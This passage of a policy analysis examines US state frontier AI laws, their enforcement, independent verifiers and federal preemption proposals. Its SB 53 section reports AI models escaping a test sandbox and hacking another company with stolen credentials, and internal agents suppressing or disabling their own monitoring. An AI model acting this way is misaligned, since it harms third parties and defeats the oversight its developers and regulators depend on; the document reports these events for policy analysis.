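| Shutdown duty dropped after SB 1047 | Easier | Little change | Lower |
| Ban on dangerous releases dropped from RAISE | Easier | Easier, with no vague standard to prove | Lower |
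| Maximum penalties cut tenfold in SB 53 and RAISE | No change | Weaker | Lower |
| Outside evaluation dropped from SB 53 and RAISE | Easier | Harder | Lower |
| Incident reports in SB 53 narrowed to cases of harm | Easier | Harder | Lower |
| Rules on auditors' competence and independence added to SB 315 | Slightly harder | Easier | Higher |
| Redactions of audit reports widened in SB 315 | Easier | Harder | Lower |
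| Responsibility for modified models clarified in SB 315 | Easier | Easier | No clear change |

Only the two Illinois changes on auditors and modified models improved a bill without reducing its requirements. Illinois legislators had an advantage because they were working from two enacted laws and could concentrate on what they were adding. Their fixes still came with new drafting errors.

CSIS concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. The overall pattern holds, but it could reflect either good judgement or concessions. SB 1047's shutdown and cloud duties were both demanding and hard to apply, so dropping them may have been good judgement. The original penalties in SB 53 and RAISE were heavier but clear, and cutting them was a concession. A process that sorts bills by how much they demand will remove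 some badly designed duties along with well-designed ones, so it can be mistaken for one that sorts them by quality.

Illinois is the exception to CSIS's pattern. It kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped, with both OpenAI and Anthropic in favour. The obvious explanation is that a demanding clause can pass when the largest companies stop fighting it. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that Illinois legislators cared more about audits than their counterparts elsewhere, having considered them since 2025.

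### Who did the sorting

Governors had the most visible influence. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and consulted an expert group before accepting a successor. Hochul turned an act that banned some releases into one that mostly requires disclosure. Pritzker signed SB 315 without sending it back for changes. Newsom's use of the expert group is the best example of a governor adding knowledge as well as preferences. Even so, the law he signed was weaker on several points than the group had recommended.

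Advocacy groups and companies supplied most of the specific proposals. The Secure AI Project and Anthropic helped amend SB 315, and CCIA pointed out the gap on modified models months before Illinois closed it. Companies' opposition had the most effect on audit requirements, which survived only in the state where two of the largest developers supported them. But OpenAI couldn't get its liability shield through the Illinois Senate, and the trade groups didn't stop SB 53 or SB 315.

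Staff are the hardest to assess because they seldom appear in these records. California's committee analysts explained the late changes to SB 53 clearly enough that members could have objected, but they accepted the changes. In Illinois, the emergency management agency, which would have to receive the reports, was among those asking for changes. The wrong section number suggests the drafting office had too little time before the Senate's vote.

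Legislators other than the sponsors also contributed. Curran, an opposition leader with no known background in AI, found a serious weakness two days after Edly-Allen filed the text, and he later became a co-sponsor. This is the clearest case in the five histories of a legislator recognizing a fault and supporting a bill once somebody had fixed it. It also suggests that generalists can find faults in areas they already know, since any legislator has dealt with auditors, licences and conflicts of interest. Few could say whether 10^26 operations is the right threshold, and that number was the same in the first and second Illinois texts.

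Neither theory from the online exchange fits these bills very well. If whole chambers could judge them, they would probably have caught more errors and debated the thresholds on the record. If everything depended on an expert sponsor, Curran's objection would not have mattered, and Edly-Allen, who is not known as a technologist, would have struggled to pass the most demanding of the three laws. She had California's and New York's texts, a specialist advocacy group and a critic who read the bill, and a legislature with that help may not need its own computer scientist.

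Five cases are too few to settle whether state legislatures can tell serious frontier AI bills from weak ones, and these five are not independent, because the states copied heavily from one another. Wiener and Bores were also unusually committed sponsors. Democrats controlled the three legislatures that passed frontier laws, while Republicans controlled Utah's, where the Republican president opposed the bill.

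The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of weak frontier bills that came to a floor vote. Legislative leaders rarely call a vote they expect to lose, so most bills that reach the floor pass, and those that fail usually do so earlier, with little recorded explanation. SB 3444 could have been a real test if Cunningham's colleagues had debated it with OpenAI in favour and no SB 315 to vote for instead, because their reasons would have been on the record.

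## Enforcing and correcting a law after it passes

A legislature that misjudges a bill can still amend the law, most easily before anyone has to obey it. This is one reason AI laws often start long after they are signed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect nine months after Governor Hochul signed the final text, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. The delay gives officials time to find mistakes, but opponents can also use it to sue, and companies can't be sure whether the duties they are preparing for will change.

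Legislators can change any part of a law by amending it, but the amendment must get through both chambers and past the governor like any other bill. In a state with a short session, an amendment that misses one session can be delayed a year. An agency that can write rules can move faster, within the limits of the statute. New York's regulator has that power, while California's agencies have very little. A periodic review requires someone to look for faults on a schedule. If a law is beyond repair, the legislature can repeal it.

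### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's legislature tried most of these remedies on one law, the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205). The act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, those that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. Developers of these systems and organisations using them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) lists risk assessments and disclosures among their duties, and notes that legislators had already narrowed the bill considerably under pressure from technology companies.

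Suppose a large property company used software to score people applying to rent an apartment. The software's developer would have had to document known risks of discrimination. The property company would have had to tell applicants about the software, assess its effects and explain any rejection. The attorney general could have sued either company for a breach.

Colorado Governor Polis signed the bill in May 2024 and published his objections with it. He wrote that discrimination laws usually forbid intentional conduct, while this one regulated results regardless of intent. He also objected to its complex compliance rules and worried that every state would pass a different AI law. He asked legislators to improve the bill before it took effect in February 2026. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the governor had "basically admitted it was a bad bill".

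Legislators had more than 20 months to make the changes but no agreed text to start from. A follow-up bill, SB 25-318, failed in 2025 after the technology industry opposed it. In a special session that August, the legislature moved the start date to 30 June 2026. Polis convened a work group in October, with members from consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capital firms. On 17 March 2026 the group unanimously backed a draft to replace the whole law.

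The draft dropped most of the risk management duties and focused on informing the people affected. The property company would have to notify applicants before using the software and, if it turned someone down, explain the decision and the data behind it within 30 days. Applicants could correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. The attorney general would have to give a company 90 days to fix a violation before seeking penalties. The draft also covered fewer systems and no longer applied to decisions about legal services.

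xAI sued in April, and a court put enforcement on hold. In May the Colorado legislature repealed the 2024 law and passed a narrower one. The state therefore still regulates automated decisions, but nobody ever had to comply with the 2024 version.

### Which of Colorado's problems legislators could have foreseen

A committee could have found some of the law's problems in 2024 by testing its definition of covered systems on a few ordinary cases. The law covered any system whose output helped with a decision and could change the outcome. An employer could therefore have come under the law because a manager glanced at a software score and then ignored it. The 2026 draft was narrower, covering only systems that "materially influence" a decision, but companies and the attorney general will still argue about what "materially" means.

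Legislators could also have worked out who would have to comply and consulted them before the vote, which would have required no knowledge of AI. A law on hiring, lending and health care affects hospitals and schools as well as software companies, and Polis brought these groups together 17 months after he signed the bill.

Other objections were about policy. The rule that Polis criticised most holds a company responsible for a biased hiring tool even if it did not intend the bias, and someone who agrees with that principle will see nothing to correct. People also disagree about whether the main burden should fall on developers or on the organisations using their systems, and the 2026 draft moved much of it to those organisations. Reading the bill more carefully in 2024 would not have settled either question.

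This happened even though Representative Brianna Titone, who helped sponsor the law, is an engineer by training and the state's most prolific author of AI bills, according to CAID. Her expertise may have improved the bill, but it failed mostly because of who it covered and how much paperwork it created.

Frontier laws are easier to repair than Colorado's because they apply to only a handful of developers, so a legislature can consult nearly every affected company in a few weeks. Colorado's experience is more useful as a warning to governors who have doubts about a bill. Polis waited two years for his changes, while Hochul agreed on hers before signing the RAISE Act and had the amended text about three months later. A governor with doubts about a frontier bill would do better to agree on changes before signing, as Hochul did, even if one thinks her changes made the act worse.

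### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike Colorado's law, it has been easy to comply with, but it did not cover the most serious incidents of the year.

Anyone can check whether a large developer has published its safety framework, but it is harder to judge whether the framework is good enough. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), treats this as one of the choices California still has to make. The report also discusses which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. Legislators reasonably left these decisions to people who would have more evidence, so passing SB 53 settled less than its text suggests.

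Outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported. The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public-records law, and the first anonymised yearly summary is not due until 2027. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but for the first year it prevents anyone outside government from checking whether the reporting system works.

The best-known incident of the year did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to state officials (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing in what was supposed to be an isolated environment got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the company's servers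 (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

The statute's wording makes this reading plausible. A loss of control is reportable only if someone is injured, and there is no sign that the attack hurt anyone or came near the law's threshold for catastrophic damage. The clause on deception doesn't require an injury, but it covers models that deceive their own developer, and breaking into another company isn't clearly that kind of deception.

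Legislators had hoped for more when they wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that timely reports would help the government respond if models developed advanced capabilities that might threaten the public. A model that escapes a test and hacks a company is close to the situation they described.

The gap was also known before the vote, because committee staff had pointed out the narrower reporting duty. Wiener now argues that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to Pho. That bill might well have covered the attack, since it would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

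SB 53 also does little to make developers monitor their models during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. In August OpenAI asked California to amend the law to add a duty to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI was already under pressure to do such monitoring, so its support is better evidence that the duty is workable than that it is strict.

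According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. The law's deception clause may apply if the agents did this outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and if it materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody outside OpenAI and the state can check whether the company filed a report under the law, because reports to the state are confidential.

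### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta has so far relied on older and broader laws. He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. His main allegation is that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

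According to CBS News, the suit is based on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law. That law also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case. No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 yet.

The older laws let Bonta seek remedies beyond SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. He also has to prove more, because a nuisance case depends on whether OpenAI's testing endangered the public, while under SB 53 the state can win by showing that a company failed to file a document or broke its own framework. OpenAI says it has been open about the attack and is strengthening its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

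The suit also suggests that a state can struggle to learn about incidents when the law doesn't require companies to report them. Bonta says there were 80 known incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. According to Johnson, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. But if a reporting duty had covered the incidents, the state would have had a basic account of each one without having to subpoena OpenAI.

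### Who enforces the frontier laws

Under SB 53, California divides the work among three bodies. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers and the public, the attorney general sues for penalties, and the Department of Technology recommends yearly updates (Governor of California, 2025). An emergency agency knows how to take urgent reports and decide whom to alert. But it usually deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, so it has to hire people who can tell a dangerous escape from an ordinary software fault. It has hired at least one, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report while at Oxford.

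New York has given most of the work to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will collect developers' disclosure statements, while the attorney general brings lawsuits. Financial supervisors are used to reading a company's account of its own risks and asking what it left out, and reviewing a safety framework is similar work. Developers share the cost of the scheme, so the office may find it easier than most state agencies to pay for engineers. How well it does will depend on whom it hires before the law takes effect in January.

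In Illinois, as in California, an emergency management agency receives the reports and the attorney general brings any lawsuits. From 2028 Illinois will also have outside audits, so it may need fewer specialists of its own, though someone will still have to understand the audits.

None of the three states appears to have published how many of its staff can assess a frontier model. A few might be enough, because there are few developers to supervise. An office with no such staff could check only whether documents arrived on time.

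### Leaving technical judgement to outside verifiers

States can also leave much of the technical judgement to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that examine an AI system and decide whether it meets set criteria. Legislators then have to decide who is fit to do the checking, but they can leave the design of the tests to specialists.

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on organisations that verify or audit AI. Under SB 813, from Senator McNerney, California's Government Operations Agency will approve verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues,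 2026) compares these laws with others.

| Law or bill | Status | Who approves the verifiers | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency, by 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Same agency keeps the registry; auditors must register by 2029 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five in a pilot | No |
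| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | No agency named; the law sets qualifications | Yes, yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Attorney general | No |

Illinois makes large developers hire an auditor but has no agency to approve auditors. California will approve verifiers without making any developer hire one. A developer that needs an auditor for Illinois in 2028 could choose an organisation that California has approved, though neither law requires this.

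A voluntary verification scheme has to give companies a reason to take part. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a real incentive to take part, but also to look for a lenient verifier.

Ohio's bill would let the attorney general license verifiers that are independent of the AI industry and have rigorous methods for the risks they assess. The attorney general could revoke a licence if the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. But each verifier would choose which risks to assess, so one could test rigorously for only minor faults and never check whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. It seems right that lawmakers, rather than verifiers, should decide which risks need attention, as Kalkar and colleagues argue.

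### Who checks the verifiers

Developers have a lot of power over the people who test their models. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers usually invite or pay the evaluators, and have limited what evaluators can see and for how long. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but disputes over what the evaluators may publish have already begun. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR described "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with evaluators, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

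The choice of verifier matters even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five approved organisations each have a 70% chance of finding a serious fault in a model, and their results are independent. If the state assigns one of them, the faulty model passes 30% of the time. If the developer can hire all five and show the state only the most favourable result, the model passes whenever at least one of them misses the fault:

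chance of passing = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Verifiers use similar methods, so their results would not be fully independent, and shopping around among verifiers would help the developer somewhat less than if the results were independent. A state can prevent most of this shopping by assigning the verifier or by making developers register every evaluation before it starts.

Kalkar and colleagues propose something like the second remedy. Before testing, a verifier would write down its questions, its methods and the evidence it needs, and a public body would review the plan. A neutral arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the developer still withheld information, the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer could not pass by hiding information. Michigan's auditor general ran into access problems when examining an automated system at the state's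 unemployment agency. The agency depended on an outside software company for the data and failed to supply it completely or on time.

The supply of qualified people is a harder problem. Evaluators and laboratory staff often know each other and think about AI risks in similar ways, so they could all miss the same danger. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those used by forensic laboratories, and teams with a wider range of skills. They also want verifiers to cover everyday harms such as biased hiring tools. All four writers belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, and a wider remit would mean more work for evaluators. That doesn't make their criticisms of the present arrangement wrong.

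The final check on verifiers is therefore a public agency, which in California is the Government Operations Agency. It will need staff who can tell a good test from a poor one, so the state will still have to hire experts. It may need fewer of them, because approving a dozen organisations every few years is less work than testing every new model. Legislators can concentrate on questions they are good at, such as who qualifies as an auditor. A verification law has to get that right, and the Illinois senator John Curran raised it when he asked whether his neighbour could be one.

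### California's recommendations of November 2026

After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws, and he released the results on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency produced the report after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, according to the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters instead credits the recommendations to the experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, who works on the design of regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the federal AI Safety Institute.

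| Subject | SB 53 now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside testing | Optional | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 48 hours, and for more kinds of incident |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on the relevant risks | Contractors and former employees too |
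| Dangerous models | No power to stop them | Officials can order an immediate shutdown |
| AI that develops AI | No specific duty | Developers disclose the computing they use for it, and the state can set limits |

The report also recommends that California license verifiers, receive their unredacted findings, and consider assigning verifiers to developers. These changes would address most of the weaknesses that Kalkar and colleagues describe, and would let the state see more than Illinois will under its audit law.

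When officials reviewed SB 53 after a year of incidents, they mostly asked for provisions that had already appeared in SB 1047 or in earlier drafts of SB 53. California's legislature had passed a shutdown duty in SB 1047, and it removed outside evaluation and protection for contractors from SB 53 before the final vote. This suggests that the drafters of both bills understood the risks fairly well, and that SB 53's main gaps came from bargaining.

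The proposal on incident reports is probably the most urgent, and its wider scope matters more than its shorter deadline. A 48-hour deadline would have made no difference to the Hugging Face attack if the attack still didn't count as an incident. The shutdown power also depends on the wider scope, because officials can't stop a model they don't know about.

Under the proposal, officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order when the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate the incident. These limits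 answer some of the objections to SB 1047, but not the one about downloaded copies. An official would also have to judge the evidence within hours, probably while the developer's engineers disputed it.

The limits on AI that develops AI will be the hardest part to draft. The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If a bill used that definition, a company could escape it by having one employee approve each step. If a bill covered any use of AI in designing AI, it would apply to an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a line of code. It is easier to require companies to disclose their computing power, because they can measure it, but the bill would have to specify which uses count.

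The first reactions were favourable, but many came through the governor's office. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) quotes praise from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who called the report "tightly focused on the most important things". It also quotes AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits and wants more of them, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, welcomed the attention to independent evaluation. Before joining the company, he helped lead the expert group that recommended outside evaluation to Newsom in 2025.

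The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. They will have to act without Wiener, who has just won a seat in Congress.

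## Whether Congress would do better

Scott Wiener will join a Congress that has never passed a law on frontier models. People who doubt that states can regulate these models mostly want Congress to do it instead. But Congress is also short of technical advice, and its most developed frontier bill takes much of its text from the state laws.

### Congress's technical support

Congress has more staff than any state legislature. California comes closest on the Squire index, with pay and staff at about two-thirds of the congressional level. Members of Congress can also get help from the Congressional Research Service, the Congressional Budget Office and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes.

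From 1972 to 1995 Congress also had the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised committees on complex technologies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how it worked. Committee heads requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced some 750 reports, about 33 a year. Some were quick responses, while others took much longer and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

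Congress abolished the OTA during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. The office then cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Germany kept its own version, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's release.

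The GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. That is about one specialist for every five members of Congress, to cover all of science and technology. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace the OTA.

California's legislature has no comparable team, but it has analysts who publish an account of each bill before members vote and science fellows who work in its committees. Their work may be more useful than a long report on the technology for catching a fault in a particular clause. Smaller legislatures have neither, so Congress's advantage over them is much larger.

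Congress also relies on fellowships. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts on emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff and co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, which includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics say such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm, but asks why Congress doesn't hire the experts itself.

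Companies fill some of the remaining gap with briefings. Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, though these sums cover lobbying on all subjects.

Dean Ball complained that state lawmakers act on an urge "to do something about AI". Samuel Hammond, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, hears much the same from congressional aides, who tell him their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

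At least one sponsor of AI bills in Congress is a specialist. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is a computer engineer with a graduate degree in AI (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the two main House proposals: the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released for comment in June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill introduced in July.

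### Competence and authority

The best argument against state regulation is that state agencies are less able to carry out the laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that the federal government has "orders of magnitude more regulatory capacity" than the states. His main example is the Illinois audit. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors will compete by being lenient, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write rules that would prevent this. Under the June draft, a federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licences of auditors who fell short.

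Bullock also points to xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more, but a federal department could if it had the power to set a minimum quality for frameworks.

Both examples are convincing, but they show little about who writes better bills. Bullock himself calls the Illinois audit provisions well designed. A state legislature can also give an agency power to write rules, as New York's did, and California has since passed its own law on approving verifiers. State agencies may still lack the staff to use such powers well. A federal agency might have the staff but not use them, since, according to Bullock, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

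A separate argument concerns authority. Biometric Update reports that a White House framework of March 2026 called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, and concluded that states should not regulate it. In June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model. No state could have done that, but Bullock thinks the administration was improvising with powers designed for other purposes, because Congress had not written any for frontier AI.

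Other supporters of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, worry mainly about inconsistency. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Such a patchwork would be a problem even if all fifty laws were well written. So far, though, only three states have full frontier AI laws, and their texts are very similar.

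Congress's record is the simplest reply to the argument from competence. Eleven bills containing most of the Great American AI Act cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he hadn't "seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told MeriTalk that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled.

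States can also correct one another's mistakes. New York made it harder for a company to avoid reporting an incident by not investigating it, and Illinois settled who is responsible for a modified model. They copied some errors too, but a fourth state can still try different wording. A mistake in a federal law that displaced the state laws would apply everywhere until both chambers and the president agreed on a correction.

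### What the FRONTIER Act takes from the states

Bullock found that parts of the June draft were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. The bill that followed, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), is even closer to the state laws in some places. It restored two provisions that the draft had dropped, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026): the requirement that the harm come from a "single incident" and the duty to report models that deceive their developers.

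| Part | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Same, but an official can raise it |
| Harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
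| Stolen weights and loss of control | Reportable only after an injury | Reportable without one |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit in Illinois only | Yearly audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for the very largest developers |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No power to do so | The Commerce Secretary can order it |

Illinois added rules on auditors' competence and independence after state senator John Curran asked in May whether his neighbour could serve as an auditor. By July, the federal bill contained rules that closely followed them.

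Some of the changes are clear improvements. The federal bill would require developers to report stolen model weights even if no one had been hurt yet. It would probably also have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so developers might have to guess whether to report a model that ignored one instruction.

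Counting spending as well as revenue also helps. A laboratory that earned $100 million over three years and spent $3 billion on its models would escape the heaviest state duties but not the federal ones. A laboratory with no sales would still escape both.

The power to stop a model goes beyond anything in the three state laws. If the Commerce Secretary made a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, an order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it on new findings. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

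Other parts of the bill are weaker than they look. The bill says its compute threshold should cover the models that present catastrophic risk. But an official can only raise the threshold without a new law, not lower it, even if smaller models become dangerous. Governor Newsom cited that possibility when he vetoed SB 1047.

The verifier's test is also hard to apply. A very large developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $50 billion, so it could pass without further precautions. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, a task that has little to do with testing models for danger.

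The bill contains drafting errors like those in New York and Illinois. It repeatedly cites lettered subsections of its definitions, such as "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered. The letters match the order of the definitions. For example, *l* is the twelfth letter, and paragraph 12 defines a frontier model. The drafters probably changed the letters to numbers without updating the references.

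The definition of "affiliate" has a more serious fault, because it covers only companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a laboratory that its parent company owns directly, so the two companies' revenue and spending might not be counted together. Obernolte's technical training and the House's professional drafters did not prevent these mistakes.

The House sponsors, however, allowed more time for criticism than Illinois legislators did. They published their draft seven weeks before introducing the FRONTIER Act, while Illinois legislators passed SB 315 within 16 days of seeing its text. Bullock had objected to the draft's broad preemption and its failure to say what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. The introduced bill narrowed the preemption and requires a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the case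 to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

### What the federal proposals would leave to the states

Congress has already rejected broad preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* says a similar provision was later removed from the annual defence bill. Proposals since then differ in how much state law they would override.

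| Proposal | State laws at risk | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration challenges in court or penalises through funding | Every law, unless a court blocks it |
| Senator Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Laws that conflict with the federal act | All others |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | General laws and rules on how people use AI after release |
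| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, child protection, rules on using AI, and the state's own purchases |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Less stringent laws | Stricter laws |

President Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), did not repeal any state law. It directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June the effort had stalled.

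The Great American AI Act draft would have frozen more than frontier laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would displace California's law on disclosing training data and parts of its law on watermarking. Bullock says no existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no precedent to follow. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to cause problems for chatbot laws in particular. A rule on how a company offers a chatbot would probably survive, but one that forced the company to retrain the model might not.

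The FRONTIER Act's clause is much narrower but has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in three areas, but the bill doesn't define "new". California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, although the sponsors plainly meant to displace them.

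The clause also doesn't mention whistleblowers or bans on releasing dangerous models. Read literally, it would let New York restore the ban it dropped from the RAISE Act. California could adopt the shutdown power its officials recommended in November, but not their proposals on outside testing or faster incident reports. A court might read the clause more broadly, because another part of the bill protects state rules on using AI only if they place no duties on developers over a model's release.

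Broadband Breakfast reports that the revision Trahan outlined on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, which would make the federal law a minimum standard. Deciding which law is more protective would be difficult. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours but covers fewer incidents than the federal bill. If the federal deadline were 15 days, as in the June draft, New York's rule would be stricter on timing but weaker on coverage. The bill would need to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual duties.

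### The letter from 203 state lawmakers

A group of 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress on 16 June 2026 to reject the three-year freeze, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of Senator Michael Moore, 2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. The signers included Alex Bores, Doug Fiefia, and the main sponsors of SB 315, Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech.

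The legislators warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against laws its drafters had not meant to displace. Bullock's point about the untested wording supports this warning. The legislators also complained that Congress would override state laws without replacing them. That complaint was fair for laws on training data and discrimination, but the draft did contain federal rules on catastrophic risk.

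The legislators argued that states respond to their constituents and can try different approaches, but didn't claim to understand AI better than Congress does. Their argument may be true even of a legislature that writes poor bills. The signers are fewer than 3% of the country's state legislators. Their letter shows that opposition to the freeze crossed party lines, but they wrote it five weeks before the FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause, so it doesn't show what they would think of Trahan's revision.

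### After the midterm elections

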